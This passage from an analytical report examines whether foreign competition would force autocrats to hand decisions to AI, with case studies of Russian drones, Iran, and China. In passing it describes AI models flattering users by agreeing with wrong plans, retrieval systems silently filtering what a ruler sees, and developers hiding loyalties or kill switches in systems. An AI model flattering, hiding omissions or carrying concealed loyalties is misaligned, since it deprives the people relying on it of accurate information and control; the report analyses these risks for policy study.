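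Lack of loyalty alone does not make a system dangerous, however. A missile has no loyalty either, and it usually goes where its owner aims it. An AI system with wide powers is dangerous because it might behave in ways its owner did not expect, or an enemy might take it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's military power as well as disable it. Both risks give a ruler good reason to keep important decisions for himself. They also weaken the premise that delegation makes a state stronger, because his rivals' systems could fail or be taken over too.

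### Nuclear weapons

None of the rulers in the four histories had a weapon that could destroy an invader's cities. A government with nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike is much harder to conquer, even for a far stronger enemy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this lowers the foreign threat, φδ. In the earlier example, adopting a technology would halve the ruler's advantage over his domestic rivals, and he stopped blocking it once φδ passed about 1.04. If a nuclear arsenal held φδ below 1, he would be safe from invasion with or without the technology and would keep blocking it.

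Nuclear deterrence does not protect a regime from every kind of competition. Hadshar observes that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany but outcompeted the Soviet Union less directly. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, 42 years after its first nuclear test. Its collapse had many domestic causes, but comparison with richer countries also put pressure on its leaders. Nuclear weapons may therefore give an insulated regime decades in which to refuse delegation, but not permanent safety. They would give it less time if AI helped an enemy find hidden missiles or disable their launch systems, though nobody knows whether AI could do either.

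### Repression

AI could make a ruler harder to remove by helping the police identify opponents and predict protests, which would put γ below its minimum of 1 in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. For example, if a ruler's advantage, μ, is 0.2 when he adopts AI and 0.1 when he refuses it, γ is 0.5. If AI also raises output by 10 percent, adopting it is worth 1.1 × 0.70 = 0.77 to him, where 0.70 is his chance of survival. Refusing is worth 0.50, because his subjects could gain that 10 percent by replacing him, which cuts his chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.50. He would therefore adopt AI even without a foreign military threat.

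An autocrat may not need the best AI systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that help authoritarian control do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. These features include combining large amounts of personal data, relying too heavily on automation and leaving gaps in oversight. A regime could therefore gain a good deal of control over its subjects with AI that would be of little use against a leading military power.

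The same ruler might restrict what his subjects can do with AI. In the model of Ottoman printing, γ is a technology's effect on legitimacy. It could be positive for police surveillance and negative for an uncensored chatbot. The sultans treated guns this way, arming their soldiers but forbidding civilians to own firearms.

An autocrat's purchase of AI is therefore weak evidence that foreign competition forced him to adopt it, since he might have bought it anyway. Better evidence would be a ruler giving AI a power he had earlier insisted on keeping for himself, soon after a rival showed what AI could do.

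### Copying software and withholding chips

AI could take much less time to build than the railways in the historical cases, which took 17 or 18 years, because a state that has the files can copy software in hours. But running AI across a whole government or army takes data centres, electricity and advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Merchants willingly sold rifles to Satsuma, whereas the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Burma under King Mindon, who had to import his machinery through ports that Britain controlled, may be a closer parallel than Japan.

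Withholding chips widens the gap between states and makes it harder for the weaker one to respond. It could leave a ruler who is willing to delegate to AI without the computers to do so on a useful scale. Until he has them, keeping human officials might be his best option.

A ruler could rent AI from a foreign company, but the company could cut him off. It might also have built a hidden loyalty into the system. Hadshar mentions this possibility in another setting, where a developer secretly arranges for its system to be disabled if a government tries to use it to seize power. Mahmud II's government let foreign officers train its troops but not command them, and a ruler who uses a foreign AI system would have much the same reason to keep final decisions for himself.

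### Defeat that comes too late

After their defeat in 1774, the Ottomans had 52 years before they committed to lasting army reform. They had that long because Russia wanted territory and influence, and because other European powers did not want Russia to take the whole empire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that countries at the frontier of AI could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. If so, a regime's first clear defeat might come too late for it to catch up.

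In this case the argument fails at its fourth premise, but the holdout still loses, because a stronger state would remove or subdue him before he had delegated anything. Whether humans stay in control then depends on how the winning state makes its decisions. If its rulers had kept the final say, they could go on keeping it, because no rival would be left to punish them. Hadshar likewise warns that a single global power would face no outside competition. She adds that several powers might instead divide the world's resources under agreements that AI enforces forever, though she is not sure this is technically possible.

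A slower contest would be more like the historical cases. If the leading states stay within a few years of each other and nobody gains a decisive lead, an insulated ruler has time to watch, lose a limited war and respond. The argument from defensive modernization therefore holds only if the gap is wide enough to frighten him but narrow enough for him to survive.

### The Chancellor Trap

A ruler might keep the formal right to decide and still lose control of what he approves. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses Chinese history to distinguish this right from the ability to process the information a decision requires. An emperor always had the right, but he could not read every report from a large empire, so the people who handled the reports gained power. Niu describes three ways this happened and finds a parallel in AI for each.

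The Qin dynasty chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the others learned to agree with him. Niu compares this with language models trained on human approval. Such models tend to agree with a user even when he is wrong, so a ruler who asks one whether his plan will work may hear that it will.

After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors sent urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him only after he had approved a campaign, it came too late to affect his decision. An AI system that searches an archive and passes on the ten documents it ranks as most relevant has a similar influence, since its user does not see what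 it left out.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could rule alone. There was too much paperwork for one man, and a group of secretaries later began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own reply. He usually approved it, because that took only a moment and spared him from working through the problem himself. This is the closest of the three parallels because AI can write fluent drafts on any subject.

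Niu's account simplifies the history. Zhao Gao soon forced his emperor to kill himself, so that case ended in an ordinary seizure of power. The Tang eunuchs also commanded the palace army, which explains at least as much of their power as their control of documents does. Ming emperors could still punish their secretaries, and in 1548 one emperor had his former chief secretary, Xia Yan, executed. These cases show that intermediaries can gain great influence over a ruler, but not that the ruler loses the power to remove them.

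Niu's statistical test adds little. It uses data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, and its outcome is whether a public database recorded any AI failure in each country in each year. Countries that had put more government services online were less likely to have a recorded failure the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise (−1.004, with a standard error of 0.498), and the version that passes the usual 5 percent test of significance uses only six countries. Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish a government with fewer failures from one whose failures stay hidden.

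The test also has little to do with rulers losing control. It measures online services and publicly reported failures, but not the use of AI in decisions or who decided what. It includes no autocracies, and a database built on press reports would miss many failures there.

Niu's example from the Netherlands is better evidence. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag families as likely to be cheating on childcare benefits. Officials had the authority to review each case, but in practice they presumed that flagged families were guilty, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned the results in 2020. An insulated regime has fewer outsiders who can expose such errors. Its ruler is under less pressure to use AI than an elected government facing strong competition, but he might find it harder to notice when AI misleads him.

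A ruler could protect himself to some extent. Niu recommends recording which documents a system left out, and pairing each important draft with a written case against it. Similarly, Qing emperors had trusted officials send them secret reports that bypassed the regular offices. These checks take time, so a ruler in a close contest with another state would be tempted to drop them.

### The weakest step

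The argument is weakest in its last premise, that a ruler who is forced to adopt AI will also be forced to give up the final decision. The historical cases support forced adoption reasonably well but not forced delegation, because rifles and railways left every decision with people. Some new technology even let rulers decide more for themselves, as the telegraph did for Abdulhamid. The best precedent for forced delegation is the general staff, which modern armies required. But staff officers were people whom the ruler could dismiss, and Hirohito could still order his army to crush a mutiny in 1936.

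Acemoglu and Robinson's model can show how large the benefit of giving up the final decision would have to be to make it worthwhile for a ruler. Let r be the strength of a state that gives up the decision, divided by the strength of a state that uses AI but keeps it. An r of 1.5 means giving up the decision makes the state 50 percent stronger. As in the model, r applies to both output and war. Assume that a ruler who keeps the decision is certain to hold power at home. If he gives up the decision, he may lose power to the AI system, to whoever controls it or to his subjects. The table shows the lowest chance of keeping power at home that would still make giving up the decision worthwhile for him.

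| Strength from giving up the decision, r | Lowest acceptable chance with no foreign threat (1/r) | Lowest acceptable chance under a severe threat (1/r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |

If giving up the decision adds only 10 percent to a ruler's strength, he will not take much risk at home even under a severe threat. If it triples his strength, he would accept an 89 percent chance of losing power. In the model, he keeps power as long as he collects the revenue, so even a figurehead would count as a success. A ruler who wants to govern in person would demand better odds.

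Nobody has measured r, and it probably varies with the decision. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so waiting for a person could be fatal. Choosing whether to start a war, whom to put in command or how much to tax usually takes days or months, so a ruler's approval adds little delay. A ruler could let AI make thousands of fast decisions, just as a sultan who armed his infantry with rifles did not choose their targets. He could still make the slow decisions himself and keep the power to replace the system.

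Kulveit and colleagues could reply that thousands of fast decisions settle the slow ones in advance. If AI systems on both sides of a border have already moved troops, fired warning shots and cut off supplies, the ruler may have little choice left when he has to decide whether to go to war. This is the most plausible way foreign competition could force him to give up a decision he wanted to keep. It would apply mainly to crises that move faster than he can follow, and much less to appointments, taxes and the treatment of his own subjects.

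## How long an insulated regime could avoid delegating to AI

Russia, Iran and China are autocracies that have either suffered military setbacks or watched a foreign army display weapons they could not match. None of them is fully insulated, because each has a strong foreign rival. Russia has probably already let some drones in Ukraine choose their own targets, the kind of fast decision a ruler is most likely to give up. But if these governments still leave most decisions to people, a better-insulated regime could probably avoid delegating them for at least as long.

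In each case, it matters whether the government only bought AI equipment, used AI to help a person make the decision, or delegated the decision to AI.

### Russia since 2022

Ukraine stopped Russia's advance on Kyiv in 2022. By early 2025, Russian military scholars had admitted that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

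Russia gets much of its AI hardware from abroad. CSIS's April 2026 study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, covers 705 AI-related components from Russian drones. American firms accounted for 57 percent of the processors, despite export controls, while China supplied less than 9 percent of all the components. For software, Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download.

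Most Russian military AI helps people make decisions. A drone pilot using a program called Glaz puts the crosshair on a vehicle and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where a second program, Groza, calculates how to aim the gun. An officer passes the order to the gunners. When the first shell lands, the pilot moves the crosshair to the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. The two programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes, but people still choose the target and order the shot.

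At higher levels, Russian doctrine calls for AI to forecast how fast an advance will go and how many men it will lose, but leaves the decision to the commander. Even this is still mostly a plan. Russian specialists rate their text-processing AI at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, compared with 6 to 9 for image recognition.

Some drones do more by themselves. The operator of a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, picks a target and the drone's camera then tracks it, so the attack continues if jamming cuts the signal. The V2U searches for targets itself, using a neural network that runs on an Nvidia module. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other communications equipment, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets after launch.

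This is strong physical evidence of delegation, but only for the later drones. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. CSIS attributes the decision to the drones, but V2Us intercepted that June and July still had modems, so an operator might have intervened in May.

The technology changed quickly. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop AI drones. A Ukrainian account, Frontliner's *Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, lists another Russian drone for 2026, the Geran-4, which reportedly finds and strikes targets on its own.

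All these machines decide only what to hit, and Vladimir Putin has tightened human control over the drone units. He ordered the creation of a separate unmanned systems branch in autumn 2025, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service is almost certain that he did so to centralize command and oversight.

### Iran since June 2025

Iranian commanders claimed to have AI weapons well before the June 2025 war with Israel. In August 2024, Rear Admiral Alireza Tangsiri of the Revolutionary Guard said Iran had put AI into more than 2,600 new military systems, according to a US Army research office cited in SlashGear's *Yes, Iran Has Incorporated Artificial Intelligence Into Its Weapons*. Phan, a Vietnamese journalist, points out that there was no evidence the supposedly AI-equipped missiles Iran fired at Israel during the war did better than older types.

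That war lasted from 13 to 24 June. Since then Iran's armed forces have "adapted, struggled and adapted again", in the words of Giustozzi, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute. Iran's armed forces have also studied the war in Ukraine. Outlook Business' *How Iran Is Reshaping Warfare With Asymmetric Tactics and AI* summarizes a *Financial Times* analysis of more than 300 articles from Iranian military journals. The articles cover five years, so Iran's interest in Ukraine's lessons probably began before June 2025.

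The next attack came eight months later, on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, using AI to help plan operations and select targets. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Israeli missiles killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The shortest building time in the historical cases was three years, so Iran could not have rebuilt its forces around AI before he died, whatever his government had decided.

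It is unclear whether Iranian officers use AI to plan operations or let it choose targets without them. The government had reason to exaggerate its weapons before the war and has had reason to hide them since, so neither its claims nor its silence is good evidence.

### China since 1991

China began to modernize after watching another country's defeat. The American-led victory over Iraq in 1991 was a "rude awakening" for China's military leaders, according to Liu, in *China-US rivalry*. Nearly two years after the war, on 13 January 1993, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, held a special meeting on strategy (Lai, *China’s Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*).

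Carrying out the new strategy took far longer. In Chinese doctrine, modernization moves from machinery to information networks and then to AI, a stage called "intelligentization". According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, Xi Jinping was still telling the army in 2017 to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, which was 27 years after the 1993 meeting.

The army is now buying AI widely but in small amounts. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than equipment for the whole army. Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from DeepSeek,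 a Chinese company, and 35 patent applications by military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip. The United States banned exports of that chip to China in 2022, but China may have bought the chips before the ban.

Many of the requests were for systems that help people make decisions. One was for software to predict the course of events, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the speed doesn't show whether the assessments were accurate.

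No Chinese weapon is confirmed to have chosen its own targets in combat. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognize and track targets with little human intervention, but could not establish how much of the technology China had built or deployed. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China was catching up with the United States in generative AI (DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, 2025) but was still developing its concepts for AI warfare (California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*).

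### What Chinese military writers say about AI command

The Chinese army's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, consistently opposes leaving command to machines. A contributor argued on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI lacks self-awareness and should guide commanders rather than replace them (summarized in The Week, 2025). Others argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

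Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for keywords. Articles that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of this increase reflects growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, and the share of them that left the final decision to a commander rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

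Xi has removed many of his commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Probasco and colleagues find that the army sees AI decision support as a way to make up for weak officers. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, mentions AI-enabled command as a way to overcome possible disloyalty. Lim suggests that Xi is betting on AI to offset the damage from his purges, against the army's stated view.

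The newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its defence of human commanders is probably his own policy, at least in public, rather than a sign that the army disagrees with him. Even if he distrusts his generals, he may prefer them to software because he can promote and punish them.

Lim makes a stronger argument about data. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and a planning system trained on their reports would learn from the exaggerations. Systems that learn from cameras or sonar are less exposed to this. Russia, for example, links each drone pilot's footage to a personal number, which makes it hard for pilots to invent hits. An autocrat whose officers report dishonestly therefore has a reason to trust AI with targeting sooner than with strategy.

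### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed this wording. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript. He also said that it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

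The statement is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since both leaders ruled out something neither was thought to be planning. It set up no inspections. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it doesn't rule out using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in AI for nuclear command and communications, where a system could influence a leader's decision without making it.

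A nuclear power whose missiles would survive a first strike gains little from letting a machine retaliate in seconds, because its leaders could still order retaliation hours later. A state that feared losing its missiles in the first few minutes would be under more pressure to let a machine decide.

### Waiting time

The period in which an insulated regime could avoid using AI that assists people may already be over. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped his forces in Iran make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discussion more than three months into the war, a speaker said many national security specialists were seeing military use of AI for the first time. Other governments can learn from this war without losing one themselves,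 just as China learned from Iraq's defeat in 1991.

The waiting time for delegating major decisions to AI has not begun, because no state has shown that an army or a ministry does better when AI makes its most important choices alone. The V2U shows only that a drone can attack without a pilot where jamming would cut the pilot off.

If a rival did prove that delegation worked, how long the regime could wait would depend on how fast the rival pulled ahead. Suppose a ruler notices the danger only when delegation has made a rival 50 percent stronger than it would otherwise be. That takes a little over two years if delegation adds 20 percent to the rival's strength each year, and more than eight years if it adds 5 percent.

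Spies, military exercises and other countries' wars could reveal the gap earlier, but the ruler has to hear about it and believe it. Brookings describes Xi as carrying out his purges while outside pressure is fairly low. A quiet period makes it safer to disrupt an army, but it also leaves the inflated reports that a purge encourages untested by any enemy. Nuclear weapons can prolong such periods by making a major war less likely.

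### Decision delay

How long a ruler hesitates to delegate to AI depends largely on who would lose power. A drone that finds its own targets replaces a junior pilot, who can do little to stop it. Software that plans campaigns would take influence from generals. Where generals can overthrow the ruler, they might delay such software for decades, as the Ottoman janissaries delayed European-style drill. Xi's generals look much weaker, since he has lost or removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022.

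Software that decided on its own when to go to war or whom to arrest would take power from the ruler himself, so he may refuse it even without organized opposition. In the historical cases, rulers usually accepted new weapons within about a year of the shock but took 18 to 52 years to reform their armies, and none of those reforms required them to give up the final say.

AI that assists people can even help a ruler keep more decisions for himself. Russia is introducing a battlefield system called Svod, partly to make up for rigid top-down command and slow decisions, according to a *Forbes* analysis summarized in United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”*. If Svod works, junior officers will see more of the battlefield and could act sooner. But their superiors will also see more and could interfere more often, much as Abdulhamid II did by telegraph.

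Khamenei's death suggests one reason to delegate early. A government that expects an enemy to kill its leader in the first hours of a war needs a way to carry on without him. AI could provide this, but so could sealed orders from the leader to local commanders.

### Building time

Access to good models is not the main obstacle. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. A regime that American companies refuse to serve can therefore download a model only slightly behind the ones its rivals use, as long as developers keep releasing open models.

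Using the model in a ministry or an army is much harder. Suppose an interior ministry downloads one to sort informers' reports. It needs a secure data centre with enough chips and a reliable power supply. Clerks have to digitize old files and remove duplicate and fabricated reports. Engineers have to test the system on past cases where the truth is known, and officials have to learn when to distrust it. If the ministry spends three years on the files while it acquires the chips, one year on tests and two on training officials, the work takes six years. Starting with a model four months newer would hardly shorten that time.

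Russia has had many of these problems. CSIS blames the slow progress of its large command systems more on organization than on technology. Developers collect requirements on paper questionnaires, several bodies own the data, and the state institutes that build the systems are better at building missiles than software. Russia reportedly used an earlier battlefield system in exercises in 2016 and had it in production by 2018, but users complained of unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 percent of their planning time on documents, so AI that handled text could help them a lot, but the Russian army has no certified tools for this.

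Chips and staff are also in short supply. Russia aims to raise its computing capacity nearly 14-fold by 2030, from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, and to increase the number of AI specialists graduating each year to 15,500, up from 3,048 in 2022. It may miss these targets. In China, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a military research centre, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

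Narrow tools take much less time to deploy than broad systems. Developers created the Glaz and Groza programs in 2023, and Russian units were using them fairly widely by August 2025. Both run on ordinary tablets and laptops and were tested constantly in the war. Russia began work on a single automated command system for all its forces in the early 2000s and still had not fully deployed it two decades later.

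### Two scenarios

The ranges below are this report's own rough estimates. They measure time from the year a rival proves that a practice works.

The first of two imagined states has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, few serious rivals, and a ruler who controls his generals, and it is at peace. The second is fighting an enemy at least as strong as itself and has no nuclear weapons, but it can still buy commercial electronics. Both regimes survive long enough to respond.

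Adoption here means that officers and officials throughout the army and the main ministries routinely use AI to help them make decisions. Delegating targeting means that some weapons in regular use choose what to attack without a person's approval. Delegating major decisions means that AI alone decides at least one important matter, such as campaigns, senior appointments or taxes.

| State and practice | Waiting time (years) | Decision delay (years) | Building time (years) | Total (years) |
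|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed with few rivals: adoption | 0–3 | 0–2 | 4–10 | 4–15 |
| Nuclear-armed with few rivals: delegating targets | 1–8 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 4–18 |
| Nuclear-armed with few rivals: delegating major decisions | 10–40 | 5–25 | 2–8 | 17–73 |
| At war: adoption | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| At war: delegating targets | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| At war: delegating major decisions | 1–5 | 3–21 | 1–5 | 5–31 |

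The nuclear-armed state adopts AI fairly soon because its ruler can learn from other countries' wars and would like better surveillance anyway. Building the systems takes less time than building railways did, but cleaning up records and training staff still take years. The state at war builds faster because it starts with narrow tools, as Russia did, and because fighting quickly shows which ones fail.

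The longest waiting time, 40 years, is close to the 42 years between the Soviet Union's first nuclear test and its collapse. The delays for major decisions are shorter than the Ottomans' 52 years because neither ruler has to defeat an armed corps first, though both would be giving up their own power. Building times for these decisions are fairly short because the AI systems would mostly be in place already.

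The low total adds all the lowest figures and the high total adds all the highest, so the true figure is more likely to be somewhere in between. The next table shows how much each delay affects the estimates for major decisions. It varies one delay at a time across its range and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| What changes | Nuclear-armed with few rivals (years) | At war (years) |
|---|---|---|
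| Nothing | 45 | 18 |
| Building time | 42–48 | 16–20 |
| Decision delay | 35–55 | 9–27 |
| Waiting time | 30–60 | 16–20 |
| Human approval costs the state no strength | Never | Never |

Of the three delays, waiting time matters most for the nuclear-armed state and decision delay matters most for the state at war, though this ranking depends partly on how wide the assumed ranges are. Building time matters little for either state, so better access to chips would speed up adoption far more than it would speed up the delegation of major decisions.

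The assumption in the last row matters most because it determines whether the ruler delegates major decisions at all. If requiring human approval does not weaken the state (r = 1 in the earlier calculation), even years of war would give him no reason to delegate them. He might still fall into the habit of approving whatever the system drafts, but not because foreign competition forced him to.

A midpoint of 18 years is also longer than most wars. The state at war would probably make peace, win or collapse before its ruler handed major decisions to AI, though by then it might well have weapons that choose their own targets.

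Russia has features of both scenarios, because it has fought a long war but its nuclear weapons make invading it very risky. Its leaders could lose occupied territory without losing the country. That may help explain why they have let drones choose targets while keeping strategy and appointments for themselves.
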